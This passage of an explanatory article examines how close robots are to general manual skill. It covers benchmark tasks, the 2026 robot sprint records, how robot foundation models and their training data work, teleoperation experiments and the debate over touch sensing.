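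The company says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. Amin and colleagues at the company had used reinforcement learning on tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes, and it roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest ones. If reinforcement learning did the same for Holson's tasks, the success rate would rise to about 76%.

Holson admitted that he had badly underestimated simple grippers guided by cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. But his original post put the dress shirt task 3 to 10 years away, because buttons are difficult and the task needs a strong hand small enough to fit down a sleeve. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt that task because its gripper was too wide, so his longest forecast may still turn out to be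 right.

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, published in January 2026, set 15 harder tasks. Several involve fast movement, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others need strength or patience, such as putting on a duvet cover within 46 minutes, carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, and taking the rubbish from the kitchen to the kerb. Some are fiddly, such as opening a granola bar and sorting a hand of poker without showing it to an opponent.

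More than seven months later, around the start of September, Understanding AI could not find an announced solution to any of them. This is limited evidence that they are difficult, because nobody knows how many companies have tried. The prize is just a medal sent by mail, and one company solved most of the first set after choosing to spend some time on it.

Some independent evidence about the nail comes from the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026. Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026) reports that the robots there struggled to drive nails in, and sometimes missed even when a team member wearing gloves controlled every movement. This points to a weakness in the hands or the remote controls, not only in the software.

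### Faster than Usain Bolt

Robots did much better on the track at the same Games. A robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds on 25 August and won the final the next day in 8.64, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds, and the winning robot in 2025 took 21.5. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) reports that robots also beat the human records at longer distances, running 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, against 43.03, and 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds, against 3 minutes 26.

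In April a robot called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, ran the Beijing half marathon in a net time of 50 minutes 26 seconds. That is faster than the human record, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). At that pace 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it, so the 2016 survey's forecast for running was too cautious.

Tiangong Ultra can do very little except run and jump. Its makers designed it for track and field, and Scott Walter, who researches robots for an investment fund, told Live Science that the sprinters had no wrists or hands and fewer joints in the shoulders, hips and ankles. This made them lighter and left fewer parts to fail. The sprinters couldn't stop without crashing. After the final, several hit a padded barrier, some gave off sparks, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. In Centrum.cz's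 *Překonal lidský rekord a vzápětí se rozbil*, Dipam Patel, a doctoral student at Purdue University, suggests having robots run the same race ten times in a row to see whether they can repeat a good time.

### Why a can is harder than a sprint

Running fast on two legs is an achievement. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at UCLA, said in CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games* that balance, impacts and the strength of the parts all become harder to manage as speed rises. But engineers can do most of the reinforcement learning in simulation, because a simulator can predict quite well how a running robot will move. They know the robot's weight, dimensions and motors from its design, and the track is flat and doesn't move. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor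 doesn't do anything".

When a robot runs, each stride is much like the last, and sensors in its joints measure how its body is moving, so it can correct a slightly bad step with the next. Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Nature Portfolio that a robot doing a sprint or a backflip follows a set path, and that the torque it must produce is known at every millisecond.

Suppose the robot has to pick up a can of cola between two fingers. Friction holds the can up. If each finger presses with force *N* and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, the can stays up only when 2*μN* is at least its weight. A full can weighs about 3.5 newtons, so with a *μ* of 0.5 each finger must press with at least 3.5 newtons. If condensation halves the friction, the minimum doubles to 7 newtons. An empty can weighs less than a twentieth as much, so it needs only a light grip, and its thin wall dents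 easily. A dry full can, a wet full can and an empty can can all look the same to a camera.

The can also moves when the robot touches it. If one finger arrives slightly too early, it may knock the can over, and the robot then has to deal with a rolling can that may not resemble anything in its training data. To simulate this properly, engineers would need to know the friction, stiffness and contents of every object the robot might meet. Cloth is worse because picking up one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest of it, as the robotics lecturer Fung (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*. Roberts says in *Beyond Spectacle* that the hardest part of handling objects is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

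### What robots do at work

Robots in commercial use avoid most of these difficulties. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot work in a pharmacy warehouse. It took boxes off a shelf one at a time and put them into a chute for delivery workers. Each box took around 40 seconds, a rate of about 90 an hour. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast. The company has to train the robot to pick up each new product, which it says takes only five minutes.

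Most companies deploying humanoids look for work that varies too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI. Much of this work is moving rigid objects, turning packages the right way round, packing boxes and folding clothes. Agility Robotics' Digit carries plastic crates in warehouses, inside an enclosure that keeps it away from people. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* adds that Figure's robots work on assembly lines and that UBTECH's Walker S2 carries loads and changes its own battery, while customers mostly use Unitree's robots for research and demonstrations.

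Robots without a human shape have a stronger record. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. Thousands of driverless trucks haul rock at remote mines. These robots do useful work at a worthwhile scale, but a towel-folding machine that has never handled a shirt with buttons is still specialized.

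### Rate and level

An optimist would point to how fast these results are changing. The winning time for 100 metres fell by 60% in a year. Robots went from doing laundry in the laboratory to doing it in a pilot, and they completed most of Holson's first set of tasks more than a year before he expected. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. In August 2026 two companies, Generalist and Skild AI, claimed that their models could learn a new task from a single demonstration.

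A sceptic would point out that the same results are still low. Robots fail about half the time on tasks an eight-year-old can do, even after hours of training on each one. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for an even higher failure rate across household tasks. In Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, Brooks says of the half marathon that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence.

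The optimist's reading doesn't take into account what is improving. If the sprint time fell by another 60% next year, a robot would run 100 metres in about 3.5 seconds, at an average of over 100 km/h, which nobody expects. Part of the improvement came from removing joints and hands, but a robot needs hands to unload a dishwasher. Progress in first demonstrations is also a poor guide to how fast reliability will improve. Holson points out that Waymo had cars on the road in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. His new figure for home robots is also only a "not before" date.

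The sceptic's reading leaves out how little effort sometimes goes into a result and how quickly that result can go out of date. Physical Intelligence reached 52% in work that it says was not a focused research project. Three months after Holson argued in September 2025 that robots needed force sensing to use a key, a robot used one with cameras alone.

The same level of ability is compatible with very different dates, depending on how fast robots improve. The success rate in December 2025 was 52%. The failure rate would have to halve between five and six times to fall from 48% to 1%, and just over twelve times to fall to one in 10,000. If it halves every six months, robots reach the first target in late 2028 and the second in early 2032. If it halves every two years, the dates are 2037 and 2050.

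Nobody has published the measurements needed to choose between these rates. Researchers would have to test robots on the same tasks under the same conditions every year, but companies tend to pick new tasks for each announcement. Even with those measurements, the rate would apply only to familiar conditions. Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail if given a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times more data.

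## Can learning from data give robots general manual skill?

If Holson is right about the tenfold steps, when a general-purpose robot arrives depends on how much data it needs and how fast companies can collect it. Language models became broadly competent once developers had trained them on enough text, and many robotics companies expect the same to happen with robots. But the text was already on the internet, and there was no comparable store of data from robots doing housework.

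### From camera images to motor commands

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes the robot foundation model that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. The model has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One part turns camera images into lists of numbers, which a large network processes together with an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". This network started as Gemma3, a Google model that had learned from images and text, so it could recognise a fridge before it had controlled a robot. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the large network's internal results to produce an "action chunk", a short sequence of movement commands.

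The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) tested models in which a chunk is 16 sets of 20 numbers, one set for each tenth of a second. The robot acts on the first eight sets, so it makes a new plan every 0.8 seconds.

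The network can't output the average of what people demonstrated. If half the demonstrators reached round a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average movement goes straight into the bottle. Many recent models avoid this with flow matching, which Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. During training, a program mixes a recorded chunk of movement *A* with random noise *ε* to get *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and is trained to predict *A* − *ε*, the change that leads from the noise to the recorded movement, with the squared error as the penalty.

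To control the robot, the program starts from pure noise (*τ* = 0) and shifts it in small steps, each in the direction the network predicts, until *τ* = 1. Some starting noise becomes a movement round the left of the bottle and some becomes a movement round the right, but very little ends up in between.

π0.7 accepts more than a single instruction. A second network can break the job into subtasks such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator can draw what the robot's cameras should see at the end of each one. In training, recordings also come with labels for speed, mistakes, and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. This lets the company train on failed attempts without teaching the robot to fail, because at work the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

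### Where the data come from

Skild AI, another company that makes robot foundation models, compares the main sources in Skild AI's *Introducing S1*. These are its own ratings:

| Source | Resemblance to the robot's own experience | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held grippers with cameras, used by people | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
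| Video from cameras that people wear | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Teleoperation records exactly what the robot's motors did, but each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's work. Video is much more plentiful, and in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including a lot of cooking and laundry. But software has to reconstruct precise 3D movements from 2D images, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. In simulation, contact is hard to model accurately enough, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

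Skild's table leaves out another source of data, the robots already at work. Industry has thousands of them, but Goldberg says their owners save little of the data, partly because a robot that makes the same weld all day produces very repetitive recordings.

Images and text from the web also help, although they contain no movements. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, who worked on robot foundation models at Google DeepMind, describes a robot that could put a toy dinosaur on a German flag. It had practised picking up objects of about that size, but it had learned only from the web what dinosaurs and the German flag look like.

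### The 100,000-year gap

In his August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. He wrote that collecting a dataset as large as ChatGPT's at that rate would take 100,000 years.

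He doesn't say how many hours a day the imaginary reader reads. If the reader reads without stopping, 100,000 years is 876 million hours. At 250 words a minute, that is about 13 trillion words, a plausible amount of text for a large language model.

The comparison assumes that an hour of moving teaches a robot as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model, but nobody knows if it does. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, or 90 kilobytes. According to Understanding AI, a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte a day, which is several hundred thousand times as much per hour, though most of it hardly changes from one moment to the next. Goldberg thinks robots need more than his figure of 100,000 years, because he considers physical skill more complex than language. In *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), a UC Berkeley News interview published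 by The Robot Report, he said that figure covered only text. The requirement could also be much lower, since robot models now start from networks that have already learned from the web.

His other assumption, a constant rate of collection, is out of date. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data within a year. Generalist, a robotics start-up, says it trained its GEN-1 model on over 500,000 hours of physical activity, or about 57 years, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). If Generalist's data are as useful as teleoperation data, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. Starting from April 2026, the largest dataset would reach 876 million hours, or 100,000 years, in about 11 years if it doubled every year,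 and in just over three if it grew tenfold every year.

### Could a fleet of robots close it?

A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording 5,000 hours a year, would produce 50 million hours of data a year and take about 17.5 years to reach 876 million hours, or 100,000 years of data. A million robots recording at the same rate would need about nine weeks. The 100,000-year figure is therefore not a forecast of how long collection would take, which depends heavily on the size of the fleet.

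A company could pay people to operate the smaller fleet before the robots were useful to customers. This would take about 25,000 operators, each working 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, all 876 million hours would cost $17.5 billion. Skild AI says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection. At that ratio, the total would be $70 billion, excluding the cost of the robots. That is a very large sum but not out of the question, since robotics companies raised $40.7 billion in 2025.

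The larger fleet would need 2.5 million operators, so in practice its robots would have to work mostly by themselves, and customers would have to want a million of them. Julian calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because companies need good robots to collect the data and need the data to make good robots. The nine weeks can therefore begin only once robots are useful, which is much of what the data were meant to achieve.

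Both calculations also count every hour of data equally. Julian says a million demonstrations of the same action in the same place would hardly help. Companies save money by putting a hundred robots in one warehouse, but a general-purpose model needs a few examples from each of a great many places, which Julian calls the most expensive way possible to collect data. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has recorded 22 years of data from robots that sorted over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but almost all of it shows packages.

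### How much does more data help?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study by researchers in China, measured how much robots benefit from more varied training data. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, mostly of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. They trained robots on different subsets and ran more than 15,000 real-world trials with objects or places the robots hadn't seen. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of training objects and places, so each doubling removed about the same fraction of the remaining errors. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations with the same object or in the same place made almost no difference.

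The team then applied the lesson to towel folding and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects. If the afternoon lasted four hours, the two tasks took 16 hours of work, or eight per task. At that rate, 10,000 such tasks would take 80,000 hours, about a ten-thousandth of Goldberg's total.

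Robots can reach about 90% on new objects with fairly little data, but that is too low for most jobs, and under a power law, removing the remaining errors takes far more. With eight training objects, the robots scored over 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and with 32 they scored over 0.9. If those scores were exactly 0.8 and 0.9, the shortfall from a perfect score halved when the number of training objects quadrupled. On the same curve, a score of 0.99 would take about 3,200 objects, and 0.999 would take 320,000. This is a long extrapolation from two rough points, and companies don't rely on demonstrations alone for the last few per cent. Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning to halve failure rates, and Generalist says GEN-1 reached 99% on some tasks after about an hour of robot data for each.

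The Chinese study also trained a separate model for each task. Toyota Research Institute tested whether learning many tasks helps a robot learn the next one. It pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of data covering more than 500 tasks, adapted them to particular tasks, and compared them with models trained only on the one task. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots and reports over 47,000 more in simulation. The people running the real trials didn't know which model they were testing, and the order was random, which is more care than most robotics studies take.

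Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the adapted models were clearly better than the single-task models on three under normal conditions and on ten after the team altered the scene. On new, harder tasks in simulation, they matched the single-task models with less than 30% of the data. When a real robot set a breakfast table, an adapted model trained on 15% of the data beat a single-task model trained on all of it.

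Without that extra training, though, the pretrained models never clearly beat the single-task models on a real robot, and they did worse in three of eight comparisons. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have contributed to these results. Success rates on the hardest new tasks stayed low, but the team had chosen difficult tasks to make differences visible, so the rates are a poor measure of how good robots are in general.

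Pretraining may help a robot learn faster without improving its final performance. Skild AI cites work by Oh and colleagues (2026) in which models trained from scratch on a task, given enough data for it, matched the best performance of adapted foundation models. A restaurant chain that can collect thousands of demonstrations of one job may therefore gain little from a foundation model, while a plumber would gain a lot from one in a robot whose jobs differ slightly from day to day.

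The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Lin and colleagues, also at Toyota, trained 89 models on different mixtures of data and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Recordings from other types of robot and images paired with questions and descriptions both helped the models with unfamiliar tasks. Turning the robot's movements into word-like tokens made no measurable difference. Training on robot data alone damaged what the models had learned from images and text, and the right mixture restored it.

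### New homes and single demonstrations

Companies claim much more transfer than these studies found, and nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model succeeded at about 80% of tasks, according to rayansmalik's newsletter profile of the company, *Startups to Join*. Only 2.4% of the training data came from mobile robots in homes, so most of what the model used there must have come from other robots, other places and the web. Physical Intelligence called the model far from perfect.

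A year later the company reported that π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with a type of robot that had never done laundry in training. It did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts with that robot. The paper also describes how people can coach the robot aloud through a new job, one subtask at a time, and then use a record of this coaching to train the network that chooses the subtasks. According to BusinessGhana, the researchers call these results "early signs" of generalisation, and Levine declined to guess when a system based on them would be ready for customers.

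The August 2026 claims by Generalist and Skild AI about learning from one demonstration also rest on the companies' own tests. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a person performs a task for 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the recording goes into the model's short-term memory. The model then attempts the task without changing its parameters. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as undoing a zip, opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small rounds of training on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

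Generalist didn't deliberately include these tasks in its training data, but it recorded people's activities in homes, warehouses and factories, and those recordings probably include people opening jars. As the company suggests, the demonstration may sometimes elicit a skill the model nearly has. That would still be useful to a customer, but it is weaker evidence that the model can learn something truly new.

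Skild gave its S1 model four longer jobs, lasting up to ten minutes, that it says the model had never trained on: potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making filter coffee and assembling a kit. S1 started potting the plant 11 minutes after a person began recording a video of the task. Skild also trained two versions of a model on the same 100,000 hours of data. On unseen tasks, the version shown a video got 66% of steps right, and the version given written instructions got 9%.

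The 66% success rate is for single steps, and people corrected each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. The Rundown AI points out that this doesn't show how often S1 could finish a whole job without help. If each step succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish a five-step job 13% of the time and a job with two dozen steps almost never. The real figure may be higher, because S1 often retries after a mistake.

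The 9% is discouraging for anyone who hopes to instruct robots in words, because even 100,000 hours of data weren't enough for a robot to work out an unfamiliar job from a description. Filming a person doing the job takes little effort, though, and Skild estimates that one video was as useful as about 380 teleoperated demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations, the written-instruction version reached 86% and overtook the video version, so collecting data for a particular task still gave the best result.

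Independent tests of these claims are hard to find. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the announcement came with no independent validation. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* says that Skild has not published the size of its model or the robots it used, and that it compared S1 only with its own alternative. Outsiders may soon find it easier to check Physical Intelligence's claims, because on 13 October 2026 the company opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots.

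### Must robots be useful before they can learn?

Companies that expect scale to be enough have a good answer to the chicken-and-egg problem. According to The Robot Report, Generalist trained the base versions of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from cheap devices that people wore while doing millions of activities. A company using this method can pay cooks, cleaners and mechanics to wear the devices, which gives it varied data before it has sold a robot. Generalist also reports that GEN-1.5 was still getting better at predicting the next movement after eight months of training, with no sign of levelling off.

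That last result is limited evidence of real-world skill, because *Data Scaling Laws* found that errors in predicting recorded movements often don't correlate with how well a robot performs in the real world. Recordings of people also miss some of what a hand feels, and some roboticists think this missing touch data matters most.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat other methods and produce general-purpose robots, but he thinks companies first need to combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses geometry, physics and step-by-step algorithms in separate modules that engineers can test and repair one at a time. A robot built this way can be reliable enough at a narrow job to sell. It then collects data while it works, which helps it improve and learn neighbouring skills. Ambi's robots drop a package a few times an hour and need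 a person's help, but customers still find them worth having. The company has since moved from sorting packages to the very different skill of stacking them.

Goldberg is describing his own company's strategy, which has so far worked only with packages. No obvious series of related skills leads from handling packages to plumbing, and each skill along the way needs its own paying customers. If wearable devices can supply varied enough training data, a company can skip most of those steps. Otherwise, Goldberg's approach may be slow, but it at least pays for itself.

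Both sides cite Waymo. Goldberg has heard that its cars combine learning with conventional engineering, while Julian describes a foundation model surrounded by layers of safety systems. These accounts may describe the same design. Julian adds that a car has a far easier job than a household robot because it does only one task and succeeds by not touching anything.

Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in the 2025 interview that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years. The data gap alone doesn't support that forecast, because companies would have his 876 million hours before 2030 if their data grew tenfold each year. His forecast also depends on his judgement that those hours will lack variety, or that robots need more than that number.

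### Jobs that last all day

Even a robot that had learned every short task would have trouble with a long job. Suppose it salts the soup and then turns away to chop a carrot. When it turns back, the soup looks the same as it did before the salt went in. A model that receives only the current camera images, as the models Lin and colleagues tested do, has no information about whether the robot has already added the salt.

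Developers can't store everything a robot has seen because its sensors produce too much data. GEN-1.5's memory covers 30 seconds. The memory of Physical Intelligence's latest model goes back as far as 15 minutes because it compresses earlier observations into written notes, according to Understanding AI. That is long enough for making soup but not for rebuilding an engine.

Theophile Gervet, the president of the start-up Genesis AI, isn't worried about this. He told Understanding AI that robotics companies should build skills that last five or ten minutes and that general AI companies will work out the long-term planning. π0.7 can already use such a planner, since it takes its subtasks as text from another network. If Gervet is right, robots will get better at long jobs whenever general AI models get better at planning, at little cost to robotics companies.

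Understanding AI doubts that planning can be cleanly separated from handling, because people often learn things during a subtask that change the whole plan. Someone hanging a kitchen cabinet may find out from the first screw that the wall is crumbling. A planner that receives only the message "screw inserted" would carry on. It could also use the robot's cameras, but it would still need to know how a screw feels when it goes in badly.

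Long jobs also make recovery from mistakes more important. A robot doing 30-second subtasks attempts 960 of them in an eight-hour day. If it fails at 1% of them, a person has to step in nine or ten times a day. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its own mistakes, it needs a person only about once a day, even though it makes just as many mistakes. Generalist and Skild both say their models now recover from some errors that nobody trained them to fix, but neither has published how often.

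## Are today's robot hands and senses good enough?

Better training only helps if the robot's body can do the job, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how often it can. Cotra mainly blames the software, and thinks software was also the main problem for self-driving cars. Some people who build humanoids go further and consider the hardware ready. Lee points to the many touch sensors and precise movements of human hands, and also worries about energy, breakdowns and repair costs. Brooks thinks robots lack the sense of touch they need to become dexterous.

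Forecast dates depend heavily on whether today's hands and senses are good enough. Cotra points out that companies already make something like 10,000 humanoids a year. If those robots lack only good software, an update could make all of them useful at once. If their hands aren't good enough, somebody has to design better ones, and manufacturers have to start building useful robots from zero.

### The teleoperation test

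One way to test whether a robot's body is good enough for a job is to have a skilled operator steer it remotely. If the operator can do the job, the robot lacks only software. In an online discussion, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one commenter says that teleoperated robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms. If a cheap program could steer them as well as people do, the commenter expects billions of them within a few years.

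Some recent experiments compare human and automatic control on the same robot. *JOIN* (2026) covers four tasks for a two-armed assistive robot, such as lifting a box. An expert who controlled everything remotely succeeded in all 20 attempts. When a program chose how the robot should grasp the object and a person corrected the grasp and finished the job, 19 attempts succeeded. With an older program that chose grasps from the object's geometry alone, 14 did. The expert working alone was also the fastest on every task.

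In *SAPS* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model controlled a robot alone, and then with a person adding corrections. With corrections, the robot succeeded in 93% or 98% of attempts, depending on how the program blended the person's commands with the model's. It also finished tasks 100 to 116 seconds faster than with the model alone. Since the robot was the same, the extra time must have come from the model.

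These results apply only to the tasks the researchers tried, which were mostly moving, pushing and opening things. Robot hardware can also do more than a human operator can make it do. In *RL-100* (2025), robots trained with reinforcement learning succeeded more often and worked faster than human teleoperators across eight real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects.

### What operators can't feel

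If the operator fails, it's much harder to know why, because working through a robot is itself difficult. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) had people move an eye-surgery instrument by hand and by remote control. On the fourth try, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control, and the remote operators broke the task into 3.5 times as many separate movements. The time gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds with each try, so part of it was due to lack of practice.

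Another part is probably lack of touch. People with numbed fingertips grip things too hard, drop them more often and rely more on their eyes. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) argue that remote operators have much the same problem, since at best they usually feel only the overall force. The researchers built a simple robot finger that moves up, down and sideways, with a touch sensor at its tip. The operator's fingertip rests on a pad of 32 tiny domes, which inflate to match the pattern of contact on the robot's finger.

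The operators couldn't see what they were doing, but they could feel the overall force with the domes on or off. With the domes on, they took 46% less time to press the correct one of two neighbouring buttons, and 33% less to roll a peg forwards and back. For the buttons, inflating all the domes at once whenever the finger touched something also saved a lot of time, so much of the gain may have come from just feeling the contact. For the peg, operators were clearly faster when the domes showed where the contact was.

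Kota and colleagues then trained one copy of π0.5 on peg-rolling demonstrations recorded with the domes on and another on demonstrations recorded with them off. The first copy needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the second needed 19. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, but the first copy was also 29% faster, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. The robot's finger and sensor were the same throughout. An operator who can't feel what the hand is touching can therefore make the hand look worse than it is, both during teleoperation and after the robot has learned from the recordings.

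Other kinds of feedback have had mixed results. *SwapBot* (2026) showed 12 operators touch readings on a screen, and they succeeded more often and with less mental effort than with a general-purpose teleoperation tool. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) automatically adjusted the robot's fingers according to the contact force, which helped with some tasks but not others. Novices who used it to insert a peg pressed more gently with the thumb but succeeded less often.

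The way a system translates the operator's movements can matter even more than touch. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a five-fingered hand called SharpaWave on seven tasks, including turning a block within the hand, using a screwdriver and changing a light bulb. When the software simply copied the operator's finger positions, 6 of 105 attempts succeeded. With that software, the teleoperation test would have suggested that the hand was useless for this kind of work.

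The team then changed the software. The operator now indicated where the fingertips and the object should go, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation controlled how the fingers pushed, slid and let go to get there. The same hand succeeded in 79 of 105 attempts, including 13 of 15 with the light bulb. *NestDex* (2026) reports a similar result with a pair of tongs. Operators never succeeded with a standard system but could do the task with a learned "copilot", and a robot trained on their demonstrations then did it alone.

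Li and colleagues' system is still a long way from a product. It needs a separately trained controller for each object, and a motion-capture system to track both the object and the operator's hand. When they trained the robot to work alone, on 50 demonstrations per task, it completed shortened versions of three tasks in 40% to 73% of attempts. The best result was for hammering nails into foam, so the robots in Beijing may have missed their nails because of their remote controls as well as their hands.

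### Where are the remote workers?

Few companies use robots steered by remote workers, which suggests that something is wrong with today's robot bodies. If the bodies were good enough, a hotel in Oslo could hire cleaners in Manila to steer robots without waiting for better AI, and plenty of people would do this work for a few dollars an hour. But the problem could be the robots' price rather than their hands.

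Suppose a local cleaner costs $20 an hour, a remote operator costs $3, and the remote work takes three times as long, as it did in the eye-surgery experiment. Replacing one hour of the cleaner's work takes three hours of the operator's time, at a cost of $9. That leaves $11 for three hours of robot time, or $3.67 an hour. A $200,000 robot would have to last about 54,500 hours to cost that little, or 27 years of full-time work, even if power and repairs were free. A $20,000 robot would have to last about 5,450 hours, or less than three years. So the shortage of remote cleaners is good evidence that robots have been too slow, fragile or expensive, but weak evidence that they are physically unable to clean.

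The same arithmetic is a problem for the commenter who expects billions of robots. If free software replaced the operator but worked no faster, the $200,000 robot would still have to last 30,000 hours to compete with the cleaner. Another commenter in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* says the real bottleneck is return on investment, because people remain much cheaper than robots for many jobs. A third replies that robots need expensive sensors and specially made grippers partly because their software is poor, so better software would let companies use cheaper hardware.

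### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues against today's humanoids on grounds other than price. He was responding mainly to Tesla and Figure, which planned to train robots on videos of people using their hands. The companies hoped that enough data would produce dexterity, as it had produced programs that transcribe speech, label images and write. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers already had a good way to capture the signal, and the learning built on that.

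Before a speech recognition program identifies words, it typically cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls onto a wire without losing what a listener needs.

Image recognition starts with pixels laid out like the scene they show. The first layers of the network detect the same patterns everywhere in the image, so they respond to a cat in one corner as they would to a cat in the middle. The computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of this design on studies of vision in cats and monkeys.

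Language models start with writing, which people invented to preserve speech. A program splits the text into pieces drawn from a stock of roughly 50,000 words and word fragments, then turns each piece into a long list of numbers.

According to Brooks, people have never had a technology for recording a touch, storing it, sending it somewhere else and replaying it. Touch is also complicated. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of four kinds, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. A video shows where the fingers went but leaves out most of what the person felt.

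To show how much this matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, fumbles with the one she finally grasps, and takes four times as long to light it.

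Brooks adds that companies may be teaching robots the wrong thing. Current methods train robots to go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The first part of Brooks's argument is an analogy. Three successes that relied on well-engineered inputs don't prove that a fourth must. One reader commented that sceptics used to say something similar about language models, claiming that they would need experience of the things words refer to. Brooks says in the essay that he and most other researchers were astonished when the models turned out not to need it.

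The claim that nobody can record or replay touch is also becoming less true. The domes in *The Missing Touch* replay a robot's touch on a person's finger, though each dome can only be on or off. *TouchBridge* (2026) turns recordings of people, including touch data, into demonstrations for a robot. Robots trained on 60 of these per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for robots trained on 60 teleoperated demonstrations, and the recordings took a seventh of the time to collect. The test covered only four tasks, but the recordings are the kind of data that Brooks says is missing.

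He might not object, since his essay praises a device from MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's own and records what the robot's fingers touch. In the comments he says he is arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, not against other sensors.

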